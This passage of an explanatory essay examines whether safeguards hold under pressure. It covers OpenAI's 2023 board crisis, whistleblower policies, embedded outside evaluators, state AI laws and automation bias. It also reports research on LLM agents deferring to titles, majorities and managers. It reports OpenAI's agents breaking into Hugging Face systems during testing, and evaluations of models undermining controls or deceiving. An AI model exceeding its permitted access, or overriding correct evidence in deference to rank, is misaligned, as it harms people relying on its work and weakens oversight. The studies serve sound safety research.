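| Request an exception | The product director | The release waits |
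| Grant the exception and answer any objections in writing | The chair of the safety committee | The release waits |

From the second step onwards, the software stays off the market if no one acts, so the director has to persuade people to act. Without these rules, the tester might have had to argue with the director for a delay.

The tester still has to record the result. If the tester leaves it out, the laboratory has a 49 per cent chance (1 − 0.8³) of including at least one of the three bad runs in its sample. A tester who knows this has a good reason to be honest, and can blame the laboratory when the director complains. The chair may need more courage than anyone, because the chief executive could telephone on Thursday night to ask for the exception. A fixed term and a salary that the chief executive cannot change make refusing easier, though still unpleasant.

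The director could also get around the rule without an exception. If an engineer traced the double dose to the power cut, the director could argue that the overdoses were no longer "unexplained". The shuttle's booster project similarly avoided logging O-ring damage by not classing it as an anomaly. The safety committee therefore needs the power both to grant exceptions and to decide what counts as an unexplained overdose.

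## Would AI developers' internal safeguards hold under pressure?

The safeguards at leading AI developers would probably get a warning to senior people, and sometimes to the public, but very few would stop a company that wanted to go ahead. Outside evaluators now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI and can publish much of what they find, but they cannot halt anything. Boards have more formal power. OpenAI's directors used theirs to dismiss the chief executive in November 2023, but agreed within five days to take him back.

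### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a non-profit research organisation. In 2019 it set up a company that could raise money from investors and capped their profits. The company remained under the control of the non-profit's board, whose directors had a duty to OpenAI's mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity. OpenAI advised investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft had committed about $13 billion by 2023 but had no seat on the board.

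On Friday 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and removed Greg Brockman as chair. The four were the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board, but gave no examples. Microsoft heard about the dismissal only minutes before the public did. Brockman resigned the same day.

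Over the weekend, investors lobbied for Altman's return. They could not remove directors, but OpenAI's staff were expecting money from them. Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. The board refused to reinstate Altman, and on Sunday night it named Emmett Shear as the new interim chief executive. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group at Microsoft.

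On Monday, OpenAI's staff threatened in an open letter to follow Altman and Brockman to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated both men and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed, including Sutskever, who said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and two new directors joined him. As concessions to the old board, Altman and Brockman stayed off the new one at first, and Altman accepted an independent review.

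### Pressure or a poor explanation?

One reading is that staff, investors and Microsoft together overrode the board's legal mandate. The directors had legal control of the company, but its value depended on employees who were free to leave. If everyone who signed had left, the board would have had about 70 employees. Microsoft's offer made the threat to leave believable, because staff could move together and carry on with much the same work.

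The pressure on the board is well documented, but there is less evidence of pressure among the staff. Business Insider, relying on one unnamed employee, reported in December 2023 that long-serving employees with a lot of equity had drafted the letter and telephoned colleagues late at night to urge them to sign. Some people probably signed out of loyalty to Altman, and others because they wanted to sell their shares. The growing number of signatures may have persuaded the rest, because an employee who refused after 700 colleagues had signed was more likely to be left with few coworkers than one who refused after 100 had.

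The other reading is that the board explained itself badly and lost support it might have kept. Staff asked for reasons and got almost none. Bloomberg reported that even Shear planned to leave unless the directors gave him their reasons in writing. Employees who refuse to work for such directors may be acting as a sensible check on a careless board.

Toner gave some of the reasons for the decision in May 2024. She said Altman had not told the board in advance about the release of ChatGPT, had not disclosed that he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and had given directors inaccurate information about safety processes. The directors had kept their plan secret because they expected him to undermine them if he found out. As a result, he had no time to organise beforehand, but no executive, investor or group of staff was ready to defend the decision. Sutskever testified in 2025 that he had not expected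 employees to feel strongly either way.

Both readings are partly right. A fuller explanation might have persuaded some staff not to sign the letter, but the share sale and Microsoft's offer would still have given them reasons to sign. The order of events suggests that the threat of mass resignation mattered most, since the directors resisted the investors all weekend and gave way only after the letter. But the directors may simply have been worn down by Tuesday.

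### What changed at OpenAI

The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the affair for the new board. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the former directors had acted within their broad discretion, but Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The summary attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust rather than concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also criticised the directors for acting quickly, without warning important stakeholders or letting Altman respond. Altman rejoined the board. OpenAI did not publish the full report, so outsiders cannot check the review's conclusions.

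If the summary is right, the events of November 2023 tested the board's power over a chief executive, but not its power to stop a dangerous model. Staff might have more sympathy for directors who blocked a release after an alarming test result. But they might also have more to lose, because their shares are now worth far more.

OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, took about 26 per cent of the company and kept the power to appoint and remove its directors. Microsoft held about 27 per cent. The board's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release. Under an agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security questions.

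These terms give directors a stronger legal defence against angry investors than they had in 2023, but they don't stop staff from leaving. Most of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so anyone trying to remove a director would usually have to persuade that director's close colleagues. In November 2025 the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings were confidential.

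### Raising a concern

Most people who notice a danger at an AI company are employees, not directors. In June 2024, a group of current and former employees of AI companies called for better protection for people who warn about risks. According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee. It published a revised version of its rules as the *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026).

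An OpenAI employee who is worried about AI safety should normally start by discussing it with colleagues. If that doesn't work, they can go to the Compliance team or use its anonymous line. Compliance staff and technical experts then check whether the right people are making the decision in question with enough information. They can leave the decision where it is, or refer it to senior leaders, an internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. Employees may also report to a public authority without telling OpenAI first. OpenAI forbids retaliation, including subtle kinds such as isolating someone.

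OpenAI handles reports of misconduct more formally than safety concerns. It aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. Its policy sets no such deadlines for safety concerns and says that reviewing them is not a formal investigation. OpenAI says the aim is to make better safety decisions by giving staff more ways to raise concerns. But the NTSB's accident study found that crews were especially likely to leave errors of judgement unchallenged, so concerns about judgement may most need a deadline.

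The reviewers also focus more on who made a decision and what they knew than on whether it was right. A review like this might have found little wrong at Thiokol, whose managers had the authority to decide and had heard the engineers' evidence. But it could have helped by revealing that officials higher up at NASA had not heard that evidence.

Employees can therefore warn about a decision but not stop it, and OpenAI employs both the person who raises a concern and the Compliance staff who review it. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, points out that a company's internal policy does not create legally enforceable rights unless it explicitly says so, and that employment contracts can disclaim them. OpenAI's policy also does not include figures on how many safety concerns staff have raised or how many decisions changed as a result. Still, Drew notes in *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with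 New Whistleblower Policy* that OpenAI's public policy followed similar steps by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and could push other companies to do the same.

### Three dismissals

In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had helped OpenAI investigate an incident in which its AI agents, during testing, broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, to audit the incident, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI.

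OpenAI and the researchers it dismissed disagree about the reasons. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, the company said they had violated clear policies on sensitive information. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct but did not link the dismissals to METR. Korbak said the company had told him it dismissed him for how he communicated with METR, and added, "Talking to METR was my job." Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email, using access the company had given her for recruiting.

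Three safety researchers fired by OpenAI sent a letter to the board's safety committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). They wrote that the company's communications about their dismissal had made former colleagues "afraid to speak".

The public evidence does not show whether the three broke the rules, or whether their safety work had anything to do with their dismissal. The claim that colleagues are now afraid comes from the people OpenAI dismissed, and nobody has published a survey of the remaining staff. The claim is still plausible, because employees who don't know why a colleague was dismissed must guess what would get them dismissed too, and even a justified dismissal could make some of them more cautious.

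The case also exposes a gap in the concerns policy. Its section on external reporting protects staff who report to public authorities, but METR is a private organisation. Someone who tells METR too much could therefore be accused of leaking, even if talking to METR is part of their job.

### Evaluators at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators lasting access much like an employee's. The following month, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started receiving it. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees got equipment, desks and access similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic has compared them to resident bank examiners. It cannot veto their findings, but it can require them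 to remove information in certain sensitive categories, and it decides what falls into those categories.

Within weeks, METR used its right to publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had been before October 2025. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. But METR also had the right to tell readers that evidence had been removed and how far its conclusions depended on it.

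Some of METR's findings were awkward for Anthropic. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of Anthropic's report. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In an earlier review of another Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) said it expected the company to revise the public version.

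Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because Anthropic can take back any authority it grants, METR has too few staff, and some of them have close friends at AI companies. METR acknowledges these ties, and it shares a research centre with some AI company employees. Money is less of a problem. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, only free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

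METR published that assessment after Gyges wrote, and its publication is weak evidence against the fear that friendship would keep METR quiet. The evidence is weak because outsiders cannot see what METR might have written about a company where its staff had no friends. Gyges's point about authority still stands. METR can embarrass Anthropic, but it cannot stop a training run or a release, and Anthropic could end its access.

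### Assessors at OpenAI

Altman made a similar promise in September. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The arrangement appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

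Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week study of how well OpenAI's own tests catch deception. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one kind. Goodfire will analyse models' inner workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work.

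*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms with OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not just because a finding is unflattering. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

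The rule exists because an employee may be mistaken or may be repeating gossip. But it could discourage the people an assessor most needs to hear from, because managers may be able to work out who made a statement when Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm it. Nobody has reported that this has happened, and the assessments had only just begun in November 2026.

An assessor with a limited scope, who knows exactly which training run to examine, may learn more in four months than one with access to the whole company. But the company sets that scope, and a serious problem may lie just outside it.

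### What state laws add

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees who assess or manage the most serious AI risks. They can report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, or to people inside the company with authority to act. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. These updates partly make up for the missing deadlines in OpenAI's policy. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the employer has to prove that it would have dismissed them anyway.

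California's SB 53 protects only a limited group of employees as whistleblowers, and only when they report to certain recipients, which do not include private evaluators such as METR. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but the law gives no official the power to block a release. The state is due to start publishing yearly summaries of safety incidents and whistleblower reports in 2027, so there is still little official evidence of how people use the law.

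From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, as The Paypers reported in November 2026. General employment laws in New York and Illinois already protect many workers who report a substantial danger to the public.

Illinois has gone further on audits. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits will start in 2028. The experiment in Gujarat suggests that how well they work will depend heavily on who chooses and pays the auditors.

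| Who | Can warn or publish? | Can stop a release? | Who can remove them? | Have they used the power? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI employee | Can warn managers and public authorities | No | OpenAI | The policy gives no figures |
| OpenAI's safety committee | Can warn the board | Yes | The Foundation's board | Its chair would not say |
| METR at Anthropic | Can publish, with redactions | No | Anthropic, by ending access | Yes, it published in November 2026 |
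| Assessors at OpenAI | Can publish, with redactions and limits on staff interviews | No | OpenAI, by not renewing the agreements | They had only just started |
| California's attorney general | Can receive warnings and seek penalties | Not in advance under SB 53 | Voters | First official summaries due in 2027 |

Frimpong distinguishes formal governance, such as committees and policies, from actual control over what an AI system does. OpenAI has a Compliance team, an advisory group, an advisory council, a board committee and four outside assessors. Of these, only the board committee is publicly known to have the power to halt a release.

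### Three questions for every developer

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose three questions that any AI developer should answer in public:

1. Which people inside the company can refuse to go ahead, and who is responsible if it does?
2. Which outsiders check the decision, and what power do they have if they object?
3. What happens when AI systems help to build new ones too quickly for people to check them?

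A proper answer must include a named person, a date and a number that others can measure. It must also include either a stopping mechanism that someone has used or tested, or an admission that nobody has done so. By this standard, Anthropic's arrangement with METR partly answers the second question. It includes a date and a number of staff, but METR can only publish its disagreement.

The four requirements help expose vague promises, but a safeguard can meet them and still fail. In November 2023, OpenAI's board had named directors, a dated decision and a stop it had just used, but the decision lasted less than five days. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask whether a stop would hold if competitors carried on. The OpenAI case suggests also asking whether it would hold if most staff threatened to leave.

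The paper proposes three measures. The first is a record of who made each important decision, including standing instructions to AI agents. Each agent would have a named owner and an expiry date, and would stop unless someone renewed it. The paper also proposes a supervisor inside each company with the power to block specified actions, such as starting a very large training run or letting agents operate outside a test environment. The companies would pay for these supervisors through a common fund, and no chief executive could dismiss them.

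Finally, each company would publish how long it took to build each model and how long independent reviewers took to check it. Suppose a company finishes a model every four months, but its only review team needs six months for each. The team finishes reviewing the first model in month 10, two months after the second is ready. It finishes the second in month 16 and the third in month 22, ten months after the third was ready. A second review team would stop the backlog growing, but the company would still finish each model before learning what was wrong with the previous one.

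The Hugging Face incident shows why delay matters. OpenAI's engineers noticed some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that the published review times would not show that a model was safe, because a review can be good or poor whatever its length.

A serious objection to the supervisor is that a company that lets an outsider stop its work may fall behind rivals that do not, and the world may be no safer. The authors would therefore begin with publication, which reveals who holds which powers but not how to build a better model. Stops would become binding only once enough companies had signed up. Even then, a company could withdraw just before a stop made it lose years of work, so the authors think lasting oversight needs a law. Small developers would also find the fixed costs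 harder to bear.

Until there is a law, the hope is that investors, insurers, customers and cloud providers will refuse to deal with companies that reject supervision. But at OpenAI in 2023, investors pressed the board to reverse its decision to fire Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Microsoft, the company's main investor and cloud provider, offered to hire the staff. This is the best-known case so far, and it is evidence against relying on investors, though they might behave differently if they expected to pay for a disaster.

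Naming a decision-maker also has a drawback. People who expect personal blame may choose whatever is easiest to defend, though people who expect none may not take enough care. Judging how someone made a decision, as well as how it turned out, should reduce defensive choices, but it also rewards people for documenting their decisions well.

The paper supports its case with fifty older safeguards, from juries to product recalls. The authors chose these examples as illustrations, so the list cannot show how often such safeguards work. Three of the four authors disclose that they also work on tools for reviewing decisions.

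### Colleagues who want to slow down

Peer norms at AI companies can also favour restraint. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

A public list of names can correct pluralistic ignorance by showing an engineer who privately thinks development is too fast that many others in the industry share the worry and will admit it. The engineer may then find it easier to raise a specific concern at work, but nobody has published a before-and-after comparison of how often staff at these companies speak up.

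Less than two months later, Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and Altman agreed. The letter may have made this easier for them to say, but the timing alone is not enough to show that it did. The Hugging Face incident had also become known that summer, and both men had their own reasons for wanting rivals to slow down too.

The 2026 signatories asked for much less than OpenAI's staff had in 2023. OpenAI's employees made a demand that their own board could meet the same day, and threatened to leave if it refused. The 2026 signatories asked a government to help create tools that did not yet exist, and could keep their jobs and shares while they waited. They were also a minority of staff at the leading AI companies, whereas about nine in ten OpenAI employees had signed the earlier letter.

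The 2023 letter shows how much power staff have when they act together. If a safety committee blocked a profitable model and most employees threatened to resign unless the decision stood, a chief executive would find it very hard to overrule the committee. But these employees would be risking money by making that threat, whereas many of those who signed in 2023 stood to gain financially from ending a stop.

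## What changes when an AI system is the adviser or the reviewer?

An AI adviser cannot sack anyone or take offence, but people still accept its mistakes, especially when rejecting its advice means extra work. AI systems that review one another's work can also defer to a label such as "expert", and copies of the same model may overlook the same faults. Replacing a nervous junior reviewer with an AI system therefore removes the fear, but the new reviewer may still be deferential.

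### People who approve a machine's output

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily. A person may act on a wrong recommendation, or miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm. In Deutsch and Gerard's terms, the machine's influence is informational, because people treat its output as evidence. Any normative pressure comes from other people, such as a manager who paid for the system and expects staff to use it.

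In 2025 Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with access to advice from ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned half the doctors to receive sound advice throughout, and the other half to receive advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The doctors with sound advice scored 85 per cent on average and the others 73 per cent, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the whole gap came from the three flawed cases, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower. Some of that difference may come from losing useful help rather than from being misled, because the comparison group had correct advice rather than none.

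Workload also matters. In another 2025 experiment, Jacob Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people check an AI system's suggestions. Some participants had to supply a correction whenever they marked a suggestion as wrong, and they accepted more of the wrong ones. Objecting took more effort than approving, just as stopping a surgeon is harder than ticking a surgical checklist. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, but the researchers could not assign scepticism at random, so it may not be why they did better.

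There is less evidence about employers' expectations. In 2025, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published an experiment in which 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. They followed a discriminatory system as often as one designed to be fair. In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness. This is consistent with reviewers doing what they think their employer wants, but the researchers did not vary the employer's instructions, so they could not measure how much this mattered.

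### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act relies on human reviewers for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Under the current text, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias.

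None of these rules apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will cover uses such as hiring and credit scoring from 2 December 2027, and AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. The EU postponed both dates in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, lists only one finished standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management.

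Article 14 gives a reviewer a formal mandate to overrule the AI system, but does not address a manager who thinks the reviewer does so too often. The European Commission's *Article 26* helps a little by requiring the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither rule limits how many decisions a person can be made to review in an hour.

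Awareness of automation bias may not achieve much either. The doctors in Qazi's study had taken a course on AI and still did worse with bad advice. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on suppliers does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. Regulators would also find it hard to prove that someone was unaware of the bias. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests, from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. An inspector could use a checklist to confirm that a stop button exists, but would need an experiment with known errors to find out whether anyone would press it.

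Article 14 sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although EU or national law can exempt policing, migration, border control and asylum. Separate checks should stop one person from copying the other, but both could still trust the same match because the system displays it with high confidence.

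### One sentence about a senior doctor

Companies increasingly have AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with some independence, check one another's work. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, built a chain of five agents to choose a patient's treatment:

1. The first added risk scores to the patient's record.
2. The second applied clinical guidelines and recommended the correct plan, A.
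3. The third played a senior clinician who distrusted "paper data" and recommended the wrong plan, B.
4. The fourth checked for allergies, unsafe treatments and wrong doses.
5. The fifth issued the final plan.

The researchers ran the chain ten times without telling the last two agents anything about the clinician's standing, and it chose plan A every time. When they told those two agents that the clinician was highly experienced, it chose plan B in all ten runs, even though the prompt also warned that authorities can be wrong.

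The working test for an override is whether the same person would have acted differently without the superior. Investigators can only imagine the answer for people, but Huang and colleagues could rerun the same agents with the label removed. The result is unusually clear evidence that the label made the difference, but it is poor evidence of how often this happens elsewhere, because all twenty runs used one chain and one deliberately stubborn clinician. The fourth agent also had instructions to stick to procedural checks, which gave it little scope to defend plan A on clinical grounds.

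A majority can have a similar effect to rank, whether or not it is right. In a second experiment, Huang and colleagues had agents debate how to repair an overheating phone. Agents playing analysts proposed slowing the processor, while agents playing engineers had correctly traced the fault to software. When seven engineers faced three analysts, a moderator that initially favoured the wrong repair switched to the right one in three of four runs. When seven analysts faced three engineers, a moderator that initially favoured the right repair switched to the wrong one in all four runs.

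### How much the title matters

A model may reasonably give a physician's opinion more weight than a student's, but it becomes a problem when rank outweighs what the model can work out for itself. Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, tested this with American medical licensing questions that three small models could answer correctly unaided. They then added a hint that a person of a certain rank favoured a particular wrong answer.

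When a misleading hint came from a board-certified physician, Llama-3.1-8B answered only 15 per cent of the questions correctly, Qwen3-8B 29 per cent and Gemma-2-9B 34 per cent. The same hint lowered accuracy less when it came from a chief resident, less still when it came from a third-year student, and hardly at all when it came from a first-year student. Nobody had told the models how medical ranks compare, so they must have learned this in training. These models are far smaller than the leading ones, which may be less affected by such hints.

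Joswin and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to read the correct answer from a model's internal activity. On questions where the physician's hint changed Gemma's answer, the classifiers' accuracy fell from above 90 per cent to about 5 per cent in the later stages of processing. The researchers concluded that the hint erases the correct answer. That conclusion may be too strong, because they trained the classifiers only on activity without hints, and the answer could have survived in a form the classifiers had not learned to read. One of their examples supports this possibility. Asked to reason aloud about a diabetic patient, Gemma correctly worked out that the patient's bicarbonate would be low, then chose the physician's option, which listed it as high. Some of Hofling's nurses similarly noticed the overdose and went to give it anyway.

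AI agents can be swayed more by a title that suggests expertise than by one that signals formal position. Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Belief in Authority*, had pairs of agents discuss for 12 turns which of two pieces of writing was better, using the older models GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. One agent was always called "General Public", and the other had one of nine titles. On one set of examples, GPT-4o's "General Public" moved towards a partner called an expert, specialist or attorney by about 8 percentage points on average after four turns. It moved about as far towards a supervisor, leader or mentor, but only about 2 points towards a judge, foreman or management.

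Two agents that talk for long enough tend to agree whether or not one of them has a title. When Choi and colleagues paired two "General Public" agents running on DeepSeek R1, the agents ended in agreement on about 99 per cent of the same examples. When one of them was given a title, they agreed on between 96 and 100 per cent. The title mostly affected which agent gave way. An untitled second speaker usually started out agreeing with the first, while a titled one more often took its own view and kept it.

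### A manager who can send work back

The agents in these studies only had to hear a title, but *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) gave one agent real power over the others. Teams of five agents wrote business reports about 43 laptops, using GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen 3.5, GLM-5 and Mistral Large 3 in randomly assigned roles. The same line-up of models wrote two reports on each laptop, one as a hierarchical team whose manager could order up to two revisions, and one as a flat team whose manager could only comment.

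A panel of the same five models rated the flat teams' reports slightly higher for usefulness (4.72 out of 5, compared with 4.62) and clarity. The hierarchical teams used about 50 per cent more computing, measured in the text they processed, and their reports contained 53 per cent more hedging words, such as "may" and "could".

The first drafts were no different from the flat teams' reports, so the hedging began with the revisions. A typical revised draft kept 88 per cent of the previous one and softened its claims. The manager could not punish a writer who ignored an order. Agachan and colleagues think the writers complied without reconsidering their claims. However, some of the added caution may have been justified, and they did not check whether the reports' analytical claims were true.

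The drop in quality is less certain than the change in wording. Two people compared the reports on 20 of the laptops without knowing which team had written them, and they preferred the flat team's version 54 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. The experiment also could not show whether a manager helps when it can check facts, because nearly every report already had the laptop's specifications right.

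### Work that belongs to nobody

A team of AI agents can also fail when no agent defers to a title or an order. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model, using five of Anthropic's Claude models. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient.

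They could not do both. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Treating 27 of them would bring the average to $1,445:

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445

A program that kept to the budget could treat only 14 patients and would miss at least half the sepsis cases. The researchers wanted to know which goal the agents would give up.

Each team had a project manager and eight coders, who each built one part of the program. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught by the teams' programs was 59 percentage points lower than by a single agent's, so they missed about 16 more patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. When the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest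 gap, at 3 points. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or even from tests of a team on another task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it missed patients or try to fix it. The researchers tried several remedies on the teams and measured the gain in sepsis cases caught, averaged over the five models. They then calculated how much of each gain remained after allowing for differences in testing, noticing and fixing:

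| Arrangement | Gain over an ordinary team (percentage points) | Gain left after allowing for testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 4 |
| Group chat | 13 | 3 |
| Named safety lead | 26 | 6 |
| Safety document | 15 | 14 |
| Safety lead and document | 32 | 12 |

The safety lead was one of the eight coders, responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any part. Appointing a lead helped largely because someone then tested and repaired the program. The document, which the project manager wrote before dividing up the work, seems to have made every coder more cautious. Using both was the most reliable remedy, while the lead alone had uneven results on two of the models.

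Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. Telling all eight coders that each was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help either, and was less effective than giving one agent a clear duty and the power to act.

The evidence for the explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect. Another Claude model read the transcripts and judged whether agents had tested or fixed anything, and these behaviours clearly explained the gap on the news task for only one model. The researchers also treated the single agent's choice as the standard, although a hospital with a fixed budget might disagree with that choice. But a similar remedy also worked when teams running on Opus 4.1 wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. Adding an independent ethics lead raised the teams'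 ethics scores above a single agent's.

### Where the comparison with people breaks down

A junior doctor may keep quiet for fear of harming their career, and an AI agent with no career can behave the same way because of how it was trained. Models learn from human writing, in which experts are usually right and subordinates usually do as they are told. Developers also train them on people's ratings, which can reward agreement.

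Remedies that work by reducing fear, such as protection from retaliation, therefore don't help with agents. Other remedies are much easier to apply. A hospital can't hide from a nurse that the person giving an order is a surgeon, but an engineer can delete the title from a message before the next agent reads it. The engineer can also have an agent judge the original evidence before it sees anyone else's verdict, and can repeat the review a hundred times to see how often a title changes the result.

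Developers train models to follow instructions closely, and an agent that rewrote its colleagues' work whenever it saw fit could be dangerous. Agents that stay within their assigned tasks therefore differ somewhat from bystanders who hope someone else will help. The coders who ignored missed sepsis cases, for example, may have been doing what their instructions implied.

Human reviewers at least have different educations and experiences, but two copies of one model have the same training, so they are likely to share blind spots. Different models may share them too. Elliot Kim and colleagues reported in 2025 that when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on one set of tests. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

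However, a second copy of a model can still be useful despite the shared training. The safety lead in the sepsis task ran on the same model as the coders and still got most of the missing cases caught. The model could evidently find the problem once a copy was assigned to look for it. But neither the coders nor the safety lead would catch a fault that the model can't recognise at all.

### When an AI reviewer counts as a second check

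An AI reviewer adds an independent check only to the extent that it catches faults the first reviewer missed, as with the nurses who double-check drugs. Its overall success rate can be misleading, because it includes faults the first reviewer would have caught anyway. A company that plants faults to test its reviewers should therefore look at the ones the first reviewer missed and count how many the AI caught.

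A reviewer that can test the work has a better claim to independence than one that only reads it. Running the sepsis program on patients with known diagnoses gives a result that does not depend on the author's title or how confident the author sounds. The reviewer also needs to be able to fix any fault it finds or block the release until someone else fixes it.

Automation bias returns when a person gives the final approval, as often happens. "Approved by five AI reviewers" looks like strong evidence, even if all five are copies of one model that read the same summary. The company could have the person judge a random sample of cases before seeing any AI verdict. Comparing those judgements with the AI verdicts would reveal some of the faults that every copy missed, if the person has enough time to look for them.
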